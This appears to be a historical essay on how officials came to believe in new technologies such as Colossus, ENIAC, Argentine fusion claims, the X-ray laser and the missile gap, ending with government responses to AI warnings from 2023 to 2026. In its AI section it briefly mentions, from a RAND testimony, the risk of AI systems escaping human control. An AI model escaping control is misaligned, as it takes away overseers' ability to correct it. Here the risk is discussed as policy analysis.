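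Historians disagree about what happened next. According to Copeland, people at Bletchley thought that so many valves could never work reliably, and Flowers went ahead on his own initiative, without their agreement. Flowers recalled telling officials that the machine would take at least a year, and that they thought the war might be lost by then (Spartacus Educational's *Tommy Flowers*).

*Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) uses wartime letters to give a different account. On 1 March 1943 Newman told Edward Travis, who ran Bletchley's operations, that Flowers's idea was "basically the right sort of approach". He was pleased that Dollis Hill would work on the Robinson and Flowers's electronic machine at the same time, because the simpler Robinson would be a fallback if the electronic one was delayed. On 12 March he estimated that the electronic machine would handle fifty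 messages a day, compared with six to eight for the Robinson.

The letters are better evidence than memories recorded more than thirty years later, and they show that Newman understood the proposal almost at once. But Haigh and Priestley found no mention of the electronic machine in Bletchley's records from April to October 1943, so they can show early approval but not steady support. Allen Coombs, who worked under Flowers, described the first Colossus as "unofficial" in *Making of Colossus* (1983). Most likely, Newman thought the machine worth trying, but nobody at Bletchley was willing to depend on it.

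Haigh and Priestley also explain where the story of outright refusal may have come from. In 1943 Flowers was pressing for more valves in the bombes. Welchman, who was in charge of improving them, complained of Flowers's "reckless use of valves" and wanted his influence removed. Flowers lost that argument, and decades later he may have merged it in his memory with the separate work on Tunny. By November, after a change of job, Welchman was helping to find components for Colossus.

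### From the first Colossus to the order for more

The first Colossus completed a trial run at Dollis Hill on 8 December 1943. It reached Bletchley on 18 January 1944 and finished its first job on 5 February. At first it needed constant repair. By 12 March it was handling about 15 messages a day, compared with one a day for each Robinson in service. Newman was already expecting a second and a third machine in early February, and on 1 May Travis formally ordered eight more. Bletchley had ten by the end of the war.

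The lag before that order was 427 days from Newman's note of 1 March 1943, or 145 days from the trial run. Engineers spent much of the longer interval designing and building the machine, so the shorter one is closer to the time officials took to believe in it, though it includes weeks of repairs. By contrast, Bletchley ordered 24 Robinsons in May 1943, a month before the prototype was assembled. Officials would buy an untested machine in bulk if it used familiar parts, but they waited to see the electronic one run.

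Their caution was reasonable, because most comparable machines failed. The US Army gave up on a similar device, the Freak, after two years because neither its counters nor its memory worked reliably. The Navy's Amber was meant to test 335,000 characters a second but reached only 800. Vannevar Bush, who later took the case for the atomic bomb to Roosevelt, had spent years on electronic codebreaking machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Haigh and Priestley call his repeated failures fiascos. An official who knew of these projects would have had good reason to think at first that Flowers's proposal was unlikely to succeed. Newman responded to the uncertainty by paying for both machines and depending on the safer one.

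### ENIAC: a sponsor in uniform

The U.S. Army needed firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. Every combination of weapon and ammunition needed its own table, and the Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, could not calculate them fast enough. It had already hired the Moore School of Electrical Engineering in Philadelphia to run a mechanical calculating machine day and night.

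John Mauchly, a physicist at the Moore School, thought valves could do the work much faster. In August 1942 he circulated a memorandum called "The Use of High Speed Vacuum Tube Devices for Calculating" (History of Information). The school's managers ignored it, according to the VIP Club, a society of computer industry veterans. Mauchly had come from a lesser-known college, and Technics History's *The Electronic Computers, Part 3* (2017) notes that he had no prestige or authority among academics.

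Herman Goldstine, a young officer with a doctorate in mathematics who supervised the Army's computing at the school, took up the memorandum. Early in 1943 he asked Mauchly and the engineer J. Presper Eckert for an outline and took it to Lieutenant Colonel Paul Gillon in the Ordnance Department. According to the U.S. Army's official history, *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961), Gillon expected "formidable opposition" because success was so uncertain, but he sought approval and took full responsibility for the project. The school submitted its proposal for ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, on 8 April 1943. The Army approved it the next day, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Work begins on ENIAC*.

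The Army moved faster than the eight months between memorandum and approval suggest. For most of that time the idea had not left the university, and once Goldstine took it up, the Army needed a few months at most. The Army may also have been half persuaded already, because engineers at National Cash Register had demonstrated working electronic calculator circuits at Aberdeen. The Navy then took over their laboratory for codebreaking. *Military Roots*, a chapter of the history *Creating the Computer*, suggests that losing these engineers led the Army to back a proposal it had previously ignored. If so, the Army approved Mauchly's idea in 1943 more because it had lost its alternative than because the evidence for the idea had improved.

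Gillon's department also limited its risk. The contract of 5 June 1943 committed $61,700 for six months of research and a report. Nine supplements raised the total to $486,804.22, nearly eight times the original amount. When the designers wanted to switch to a promising new kind of memory, Gillon kept ENIAC on proven circuits and obtained a separate contract for a second machine that would use the new memory.

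Government experts on computing were less enthusiastic. Warren Weaver, who monitored computing projects for the National Defense Research Committee, left ENIAC off a list he gave the mathematician John von Neumann of machines that might help the bomb designers at Los Alamos. Technics History's *The Electronic Computers, Part 4* (2017) says that Weaver and his committee doubted that ENIAC was feasible or would be ready in time. They were partly right about the timing, because the Army did not formally dedicate the machine until February 1946, after the war it was meant for had ended. But the omission kept von Neumann from judging ENIAC for himself, and he heard of it only because he met Goldstine by chance on a railway platform. Weaver's panel later distributed a *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* by Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, as part of a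 survey of the most important computers.

### Zuse in Germany

Konrad Zuse, the engineer who built Germany's first computers, had more official support than is often remembered, according to Rojas (2023) in *Konrad Zuse's Early Computers*. He started in his parents' living room with money from friends and relatives. In 1941 he demonstrated his Z3 calculating determinants, and his company received a loan and then a military contract to supply a better machine, the Z4, to the aircraft maker Henschel. He also built two special machines that calculated corrections to the wings of flying bombs. Goldstrasz and Pantle, however, argue that the war did him more harm than good.

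The German army drafted Konrad Zuse twice and released him both times to do structural analysis for the aircraft maker Henschel. Officials wanted him as an aircraft engineer and let him build computers in the time left over. They also had less reason than the Americans to expect much from his machines, which used electromagnetic relays. ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes, could multiply roughly 1,000 times as fast as his Z3.

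Zuse's Z4 computer survived because of a misunderstanding. It was then called the V4, and in 1945 one of his employees got it out of Berlin by letting people think it belonged with the V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets that were supposed to save Germany. The officials who helped move it may have believed it was decisive, but for reasons unrelated to computing.

### Why there is no date for "decisive"

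The purpose of an atomic bomb was clear, so historians can look for the day on which leaders accepted that it would decide a war. There is no comparable day for the computer because officials adopted each of its uses separately.

| Date | Official customer | What the customer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | US Army Ordnance Department | Firing tables |
| May 1944 | Bletchley Park | More machines to find Tunny wheel settings |
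| December 1945 | Los Alamos | Calculations for a hydrogen bomb |
| 1947 | US Navy codebreakers | One machine for many codebreaking tasks |
| 1950s | US Air Force | Air defence |

ENIAC came too late for the wartime tables. Its first operational job, on 10 December 1945, was a thermonuclear calculation for Los Alamos, according to *ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer)*. The Army was right that the machine would work but misjudged what it would first be useful for.

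In 1944 the Navy hired MIT to develop an aircraft simulator for training pilots and testing designs. MIT never built the simulator, and the work turned instead into a general-purpose computer called Whirlwind. Mathematicians in the Office of Naval Research, whose job was to supervise computer research, opposed Whirlwind, but in the 1950s the Air Force based its air defence network, SAGE, on it.

An official who judges such a machine by the task in front of her will tend to undervalue it. Suppose a computer has ten possible uses, and each has a 10 percent chance of proving very important. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. An official who considers only firing tables sees 10 percent. The other nine uses belong to departments she never speaks to, or nobody has thought of them yet. (In practice the chances are not independent.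 ENIAC could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers in its electronic memory, which restricted everything that anyone tried to do with it.)

The Navy's codebreakers were among the first officials to pay for a general-purpose computer, perhaps because they had been paying for each specialized machine and could estimate what a general one would save. During the war, the National Cash Register plant in Dayton had built about 1,200 codebreaking machines of about 140 types. In 1947 naval intelligence ordered a general-purpose computer, hoping that a program could replace many of the specialized machines.

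At the end of the war, according to *Military Roots*, the prevailing view was that the government might need several large computers and that hardly anyone else would need one. Two naval officers wanted to start a company to keep the Navy's engineers together, but all seventeen firms the founders approached declined to invest. American spending on computing equipment then rose from $10 million a year in 1953 to more than $1 billion in 1961. That year, the Army published a history of its own computers, in which Kempf (1961) thought it too early to make "even a good guess" at how computers would affect mankind, though he was certain that they had brought a change equal to the Industrial Revolution. Officials in 1943 could not have been expected to predict those effects better than he could in 1961.

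### What secrecy did to recognition

The British kept Colossus secret until the mid-1970s, so for three decades hardly any official outside codebreaking could use it as evidence of what electronics could do. Brian Randell, a historian of computing, and Coombs discussed the machine at a conference in Los Alamos in June 1976. The Computer History Museum's *Evening Session on COLOSSUS* (2017) is a transcript of that discussion.

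Colossus showed that large numbers of valves could work together, and keeping it secret probably delayed recognition of this by about two years at most. Colossus did its first job in February 1944, and in February 1946 anyone could read about ENIAC, which had some 19,000 valves. In between, evidence from Colossus might have eased the doubts of Weaver's committee. The US Navy's codebreakers learned the details soon after the British built the machine, but it isn't clear that anyone told the committee.

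Copeland has suggested that personal computers and the internet might have arrived a decade or more earlier if the British had made the Colossus machines public in 1945. Haigh and Priestley call this fanciful, with good reason. The designers had wired Colossus around the wheels of one German cipher machine, and Newman wrote in June 1945 that nobody would need Colossus once the work on Tunny was over. He proposed keeping two and giving the counters from the others to groups planning general computers. People also took what they had learned with them. Newman went to Manchester that autumn to set up a computing laboratory, and the first electronic computer to store its own program ran there in June 1948. He got the money for the laboratory even though he could not tell the people who paid for it what he had seen at Bletchley.

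Secrecy also distorted the record historians use to measure the delay. Randell wrote the first history of Colossus from interviews, while the wartime papers were still classified, and later writers built on it. Flowers remembered expecting Bletchley to ask for many more machines after the first one succeeded, but said, "We never heard from them." But in a note of 7 February 1944, two days after the machine's first job, Newman was already looking forward to Colossus 2 and Colossus 3.

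## Technologies and threats that governments believed in too soon

Officials who believed early in the atomic bomb, radar and the electronic computer now look wise because all three worked. President Juan Perón of Argentina believed just as quickly in a fusion reactor that did not work. Other governments, with far better advisers, have overrated a new weapon or a rival's progress. These mistakes happened under several of the same conditions that helped Britain recognise radar in three weeks.

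### Fusion on Huemul Island

Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, arrived in Argentina in August 1948, one of many German-speaking engineers and scientists who moved there after the war. The aircraft designer Kurt Tank introduced him to Perón on 24 August. Richter offered to produce power from controlled nuclear fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the Sun. Perón later told reporters that Richter had explained "all the secrets of nuclear physics" to him in half an hour.

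Perón did not ask Richter for a test. When a fire damaged Richter's first laboratory, Richter blamed saboteurs, demanded a site safe from spies, and went on a foreign tour that looked like a threat to leave. The government then built him a secret laboratory on Huemul Island, in an Andean lake, and the construction caused a national shortage of brick and cement.

On 16 February 1951 Richter reported success. He had fed hydrogen into an electric arc, and his instruments, including a Geiger counter, seemed to show fusion. A week later a technician suggested that a photographic plate had accidentally tilted and spoiled the temperature reading, but Richter refused to repeat the run. On 24 March Perón announced the result to the world's press. According to *Proyecto Huemul*, an account by the international fusion project ITER, he promised that Argentina would sell energy in half-litre bottles,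 like milk.

Most foreign physicists dismissed the claim within weeks. Hans Thirring, who directed Vienna's Institute for Theoretical Physics, put the odds at 99 to 1 that the event had happened only in the imagination of "a crank or a fraud". Perón kept believing the claim until 1952, when the naval officer supervising the project persuaded him to send inspectors, who watched demonstrations for four days that September. The physicist José Balseiro calculated that fusion needed a temperature of about 40 million degrees, while the arc could reach 100,000 at most. He also noticed that Richter's radiation detectors responded whenever the arc fired, even with no fuel in it, but the inspectors' own detectors showed little.

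*Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive* (Luzuriaga, 2005) translates part of the report by another inspector, the electrical engineer Mario Bancora. Bancora recognised the device as a "singing arc", a circuit that engineers had known for about fifty years. He built one in his own laboratory, and it set off a Geiger counter a metre and a half away. Because such an arc sets off the counter with or without fusion, the counter's readings had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed anybody's mind.

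A military team occupied the island on 22 November 1952. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) relayed an unconfirmed report that the government had dismissed all 300 workers and arrested Richter. The project had cost about 62 million pesos, which ITER valued in 2011 at close to 250 million euros in that year's money. Four days of inspection had discredited the project, which Perón had believed in for 1,551 days, counting from his first meeting with Richter to the occupation.

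Argentina had physicists who could have done the same work much earlier. Luzuriaga blames the secrecy around the project and the physicists' distrust of the government. Perón's purge of the universities had removed more than 1,000 professors from their posts, and the country's most prominent physicist, Enrique Gaviola, would offer his services only as a member of Richter's "firing squad". Perón could easily dismiss such critics as political enemies, and the people he trusted could not judge Richter.

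The false claim prompted useful research in the United States. Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton astrophysicist, heard the news and concluded that an arc could not heat the gas enough. He then wondered how a magnetic field might hold a hot gas for longer. According to OSTI's *Origins of U.S. International Fusion Collaborations*, a US Energy Department chronology, he explained his idea to the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 May 1951, 48 days after Perón's announcement, and submitted a written proposal in July. The commission gave him $50,000 for an experiment. Caro and Mariscotti (2023), in *Acerca de los avances en fusión nuclear anunciados recientemente*, say that Huemul, despite lacking proper scientific support, triggered the first fusion experiment that the US government paid for.

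The publicity around Richter's claim got American officials to consider fusion, and a $50,000 grant was small enough that they could justify it without believing him. Perón had acted on the same claim as if it were nearly certain.

### The X-ray laser

The claims made for the American X-ray laser in the 1980s were much more credible than Richter's. They came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, and the physical effect was real. The designers wanted to surround a nuclear bomb in space with many lasers. When the bomb exploded, its X-rays would power the lasers, and each would fire a beam at a missile just before being destroyed by the explosion.

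Scientists could test the laser only in underground nuclear explosions, with instruments that had to take their readings almost instantly. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), looked into a newspaper report that these readings were wrong. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) found agreement that the device had worked as a laser but disagreement about its power, because the intense pulse interacted with the measuring device. Livermore presented results to Pentagon officials in June 1985 and had to give them revised figures in July. GAO did not accept that the instruments had a "design flaw", and saw no reason why the next test should have been delayed.

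Proof that the laser worked was only weak evidence that it could stop a missile, because a weapon needs a particular brightness. Edward Teller, a prominent physicist and a founder of Livermore, was less cautious than some of his colleagues. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) quotes his letters to senior officials. In December 1983 he told George Keyworth, President Ronald Reagan's science adviser, that the test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about Super-Excalibur, a far brighter version that had not yet had a nuclear test. He said that one laser module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every land-based Soviet missile.

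Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the programme, drafted letters correcting both claims. He wrote of the desk-sized weapon, "Not impossible, but very unlikely." The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send the letters, and he did not. Woodruff made his case to Keyworth and Nitze in person, but told GAO that he never had the chance to do so with Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller.

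GAO found that the laboratory's official briefings had made claims similar to most of those that Woodruff objected to, and that his own memorandum of January 1984 had described two of the three test measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The Livermore scientists whom GAO interviewed disagreed about Teller's accuracy, but most of those with an opinion thought it conceivable, or at least not impossible, that Super-Excalibur could arrive as soon as he said. An official in a hurry might mistake that for a judgment that it was probable. Congressman Pete Stark demanded that GAO retract the report as misleading and biased, and the agency refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

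The extent of the laser's influence on Reagan is uncertain. Livermore scientists briefed a White House science panel on it in June 1982 and again on 17 February 1983, five weeks before Reagan's speech announcing the missile defence programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative. But the Teller letters that GAO examined all came after that speech, so they cannot have prompted it. Batzel thought that Keyworth, a physicist, knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would allow for it.

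The laser's role in the programme's later planning is clearer. A Soviet X-ray laser could threaten American defences in space, so the United States had to know whether one was feasible. The Energy Department argued that the United States could assess Soviet work only by doing the same research. This argument justified a research programme, but it would have justified one for almost any weapon the Soviets might conceivably build, and a disappointing test could not refute it. The United States never fielded an X-ray laser.

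### Racing rivals who were not racing

Governments can also be mistaken about who else is building a technology, even when they are right to believe in it. The Allied scientists working on the atomic bomb thought they were racing Germany, where chemists had discovered fission. They did not know that the German programme had stayed small after Speer's decision of 1942. The American project went on to absorb 0.4 percent of national income in its peak year. In July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender, Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition about the bomb's use against Japan, in which they recalled that they had meant it as a defence against the Germans.

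The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. In October 1941, when Roosevelt ordered urgent research, Speer had not yet made his choice, and a German monopoly would have been so terrible that even a 10 percent chance justified a great deal of spending. By 1943 the fear was out of date, but nobody in Washington had good enough information to drop it. The fear also shortened the American recognition lag, because without a German rival Roosevelt might have left such an expensive project until after the war.

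Belief in a missile gap also began with good evidence. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Dwight Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. By the summer of 1958 the US Air Force and the CIA expected them to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. Such a force might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

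The test and Sputnik showed that the Soviets could build a long-range missile, but gave little indication of how many they would build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", and he wanted his rivals to believe it whether or not it was true. The Air Force, which stood to get more missiles of its own if the estimate was high, also encouraged the false belief that the Soviets were building them in large numbers.

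In fact the Soviets had decided in 1958 against a rapid build-up, and satellite photographs showed in 1961 that there had not been one. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, remembered the new estimate as four Soviet missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. It was so secret that few of the people who had spent years planning around the gap could read it. On 21 October a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, made a speech that let the Soviets know the Americans had found out. The belief had lasted almost four years after the Gaither Report, and in that time the United States had rushed to build missiles.

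Intelligence estimates sometimes understate a threat. After the war American officials expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they took four years. But the missile gap was the second time in a few years that the Americans had overestimated Soviet forces. Between 1954 and 1957 they had credited the Soviets with hundreds of long-range bombers and built up a fleet of more than 2,500 of their own in response. In 1956 the Soviets had about 30 of their newest bomber, which could not reach the continental United States.

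### Comparing the mistakes with the successes

| Belief | Main source | Check before leaders committed | Sponsor with access | Feared rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huemul, 1948 | Richter alone | None | Tank | No |
| X-ray laser, 1983–84 | Livermore | Secret reviews, disputed data | Teller | Soviet Union |
| German bomb, from 1942 | Physicists, many of them refugees | Little news from Germany | Bush | Germany |
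| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Air Force, CIA, Khrushchev's boasts | No clear photographs until 1961 | Gaither panel | Soviet Union |
| Radar, 1935 (correct) | Watson-Watt | A test that an official watched | Wimperis | Germany |
| British bomb, 1941 (correct) | MAUD Committee | Fifteen months' work by sceptics | Lindemann | Germany |

Every case in the table had a sponsor with access to the leader, and all but one involved fear of a rival. These conditions speed up belief whether the claim is true or false, so a government that has both should not treat its quick belief as evidence that the claim is true.

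Secrecy doesn't separate the two groups either. The British hid both radar and the MAUD findings, but they shared the secrets with doubters such as Dowding and the MAUD members, whereas Perón kept out everyone who might have said no. The X-ray laser fits this pattern least well, because outside scientists reviewed the programme throughout. They questioned how bright the laser was, but a leader who had read only Teller's letter would not have known this was in doubt.

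Richter and Watson-Watt both stood to gain if officials believed them, as inventors nearly always do. A source's stake in being believed is a reason to check a claim, but it is weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

### The trade-off between speed and error

An official who acts on less evidence will recognise real technologies sooner and will also believe in more false ones. Suppose 1,000 inventors bring claims to a ministry and 10 of the claims are real. Reports are as reliable as in the earlier example of Wald's method, but the official never rejects a claim outright. She accepts it once favourable reports lead by a fixed number, and otherwise waits for more. If a report arrives every two months, the results are:

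| Lead required | Average wait for a real technology | False claims accepted, out of 990 | Share of accepted claims that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 110 | 8% |
| 3 | 12 months | 37 | 21% |
| 5 | 20 months | 4 | 71% |
| 7 | 28 months | Fewer than 1 | 96% |

Each extra step in the required lead adds four months to the wait and removes two-thirds of the remaining false claims. No required lead gives both a short wait and few mistakes, so the right choice depends on what the official will do next. A ministry that threatens a rival on the basis of 110 weapons that don't exist will not last long, but one that funds 110 mistaken inventors at $50,000 each spends $5.5 million, much less than the Manhattan Project cost in a single month at its height.

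Better evidence makes this trade-off less severe. If the ministry could put every invention through a test that real devices always pass and false ones pass one time in a hundred, it would accept all 10 real technologies and about 10 false ones as soon as the results came in. Bancora's experiment with the singing arc and the flight at Daventry were tests of that sort. Leaders who want to believe sooner without being wrong more often should therefore spend money on tests before they relax their standards. Such tests may not exist for claims about a rival's plans, though. The Americans, for example, could not photograph the Soviet missile sites properly until they had satellites.

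Nobody knows how often governments believe in a technology too soon. The Naval Consulting Board counted the letters it received, but no office has kept a list of the claims that leaders accepted and how they turned out. Huemul is famous because Perón announced it to the world. When a minister quietly funds and cancels a useless weapon, historians have little to find, and if the work was secret they may find nothing. The famous successes are also a selected sample, so comparing four mistakes with a handful of successes is not enough to estimate whether one in ten quick beliefs is wrong or nine in ten.

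## What officials made of AI warnings and briefings from 2023 to early 2026

The US government made its first large decision about frontier AI before most people had heard of the technology. On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, credits the decision to a handful of officials who were already convinced that AI was important when they arrived in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he says the strongest technical evidence was a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to the group while most of Washington was busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

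The lag was 988 days counting from that paper, dated 23 January 2020, compared with 799 days between Einstein's letter and Roosevelt's order to hurry. But the restrictions don't show that the government as a whole believed in powerful AI. Buchanan calls his views in 2021 hypotheses he couldn't prove to anyone. Officials justified the controls by pointing out that the chips were also useful for nuclear weapons and codebreaking, so the policy made sense even to someone who expected AI to stall.

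Most other officials first had to weigh the claim in 2023. The evidence by then was chatbots that anyone could try, some benchmark scores, and forecasts, many of which came from the people selling the chatbots.

### 2023: promises, money and one legal duty

Britain was the first government to commit money. On 24 April 2023, 145 days after ChatGPT's release, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such chatbots. In the announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers mostly talked about economic growth and "sovereign" national capabilities. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and AI for public services, and they valued safety largely because it would help people trust the products.

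In Washington, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May 2023. Sullivan and the president's chief of staff attended, and Biden dropped by. According to the White House (2023), they discussed how to evaluate AI systems and protect them from attack, and the chief executives "committed to continue engaging with the Administration". Nobody made a binding commitment. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) announced $140 million that day for seven research institutes working on subjects such as agriculture, climate and education, which officials could have approved without hearing any warnings about AI.

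The best-known warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 people signed it (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

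Sunak replied that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, wrote in its newsletter that the White House had changed its attitude rapidly. The press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months earlier, but a federal research plan now called for work on the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work. The statement can't have caused this change, because Washington had published the plan a week earlier. Sunak's £100 million also came five weeks before the statement.

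The warnings may have changed what Britain did with the money. In June the investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce, and ministers put safety research first, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) reported that by September the taskforce was building a team to test the most advanced models, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". The department had one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. Eleven months later the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute and had more than 30 technical researchers.

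On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. This was the only binding duty that the American or British government placed on them that year, and it gave officials no power to stop a release. On 1 and 2 November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that AI might cause catastrophic harm.

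| Date | Step | Money | Staff | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | British taskforce | £100 million | 1 AI researcher in June 2023, over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 | None |
| 4 May 2023 | White House meeting | $140 million, for general research | None announced | None |
| 30 May 2023 | Replies to the extinction statement | None | None | None |
| 30 October 2023 | US executive order | None of its own | Over 1,000 hires across agencies in 2023 and 2024, by Buchanan's estimate | Duty to report |
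| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | None | None | None |
| 24 October 2024 | US national security memorandum | None of its own | Instructions to existing agencies | None |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order | None | None | Duty to report ends |

### The memorandum of 2024 and the reversal of 2025

The memorandum told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, and limited how they could use them. Its drafters had trouble explaining what was new. Buchanan recalls a line in the introduction about a shift not just to AI but within it. He says many people in those agencies would answer that they had worked on AI for a long time and had funded research on it in the 1980s. He wanted to know how quickly they could get a newly released model onto classified networks and redesign their work around it. Officials who think they already have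 the technology are hard to persuade, because each new report sounds to them like more of the same.

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, 448 days after Biden signed it. The revocation is poor evidence of what the new officials believed about AI, because a president who expected AI to be decisive might well remove rules that he thought would slow American companies down. Some of the old beliefs also survived. Trump's own AI plan included tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which Buchanan wishes he had imposed sooner, but by late 2025 the administration had not yet acted on them.

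By early 2026 the government cared enough about access to Anthropic's models to punish the company over it. It labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation usually reserved for Chinese companies suspected of spying, according to The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026). Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI until the previous summer, called the decision a nearly tyrannical attack on private property. The designation was a much stronger act than anything in the table, but it shows only that officials wanted the models on their own terms, and they might have treated any stubborn supplier the same way.

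### What officials said they believed in 2025

Buchanan was unusually direct after leaving office. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025), he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that his team had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after they left. Klein was frustrated that officials described perhaps the most transformative technology in history as two or three years away, yet nearly everything they had asked of the companies was voluntary. Buchanan answered that a government should understand what it is doing and why before it acts, and that it is consistent to expect AGI soon "without having the 14-point plan".

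If Buchanan spoke for his colleagues, the White House believed powerful AI was real, or nearly so, but had only hired people and set up an institute to test models. But he was one of the most convinced people there. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, replied in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein was too certain AGI was imminent. Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came, much the same view that Roosevelt held of the bomb in 1939.

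On 25 March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, who was not an official and spoke for himself, told a Senate subcommittee what "decisive" might mean for AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 percent of humans. His first problem was that such a model might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to exploit holes in an enemy's cyberdefences so well that one strike would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind.

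Mitre's second problem, by contrast, was that AGI might shift power slowly, through how well each country's armed forces used it. The history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology widely matters more than inventing it first. His third and fourth problems were amateurs who learn to build dangerous weapons and AI systems that escape human control. The fifth was instability, since a government may act on what it thinks a rival's AI can do and be badly wrong, as the United States was about the missile gap. He claimed only that AGI was plausible, but argued that its consequences would be so large that officials should plan for it. Planning takes little effort, so under the threshold formula a large B could justify it without a high p.

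The most specific official forecast came from Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, in May 2025. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that the Commission now expected it "already next year", about a quarter of a century sooner. She was arguing for a more flexible budget (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). The EU had committed 90 percent of its budget in advance, and she named AI alongside storms and floods as things nobody could plan for.

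RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that more than 70 scientists had signed a letter asking Ursula von der Leyen to retract her forecast and seek impartial evidence. By 17 November the letter had more than 200 signatures. Critics traced her claim to statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia, according to The National's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025). In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) accused the Commission of relying on the views of American technology executives.

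The letter's signatories had a point about von der Leyen's sources, but her forecast has held up better than they expected. Eleven months after the speech, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview and its skill at hacking. That doesn't make her reasoning in May 2025 good, since executives with something to sell would probably have made the same prediction whether or not it was right.

### Uneven awareness in Europe

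One leader's remark is weak evidence of how much a government knows. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) examined the money, staff and powers that European governments had put into following frontier AI, and found Britain well ahead of the others. Its AI institute had been promised another £240 million, had exemptions from normal civil service pay, and had wide access to American models for testing. By an informed estimate, the institute and its parent department had at least 300 people working on AI policy and awareness.

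The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half of what the British institute had, to cover a much larger jurisdiction. Unlike its British counterpart, it has a legal mandate to demand information from AI companies and regulate them, but defence and national security are outside its remit. France joined several existing institutes under one name, and critics worry about the combined body's budget and rivalry between its parts. Germany had no equivalent body, and many of its best AI scientists were working in Silicon Valley or for other countries' institutes, so officials in Berlin had fewer people to ask whether a company's claims were true.

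The researchers attributed this partly to AI's "jagged frontier". In 2025 models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they could not reliably run a small vending machine business or notice a fourth stripe added to an Adidas logo. Someone who checks on AI only occasionally can conclude either that it is highly capable or that it fails at simple tasks.

### Calls for a government project

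Some people used the atomic comparison to argue for a government AI project. In *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon, perhaps as Boeing does. He presented this as a prediction, but he also thought it was right. He wrote that startups could not keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that no chief executive should command a weapon of that power. He also argued that commercial rivals would struggle to slow down together if they needed to use some of their lead for safety.

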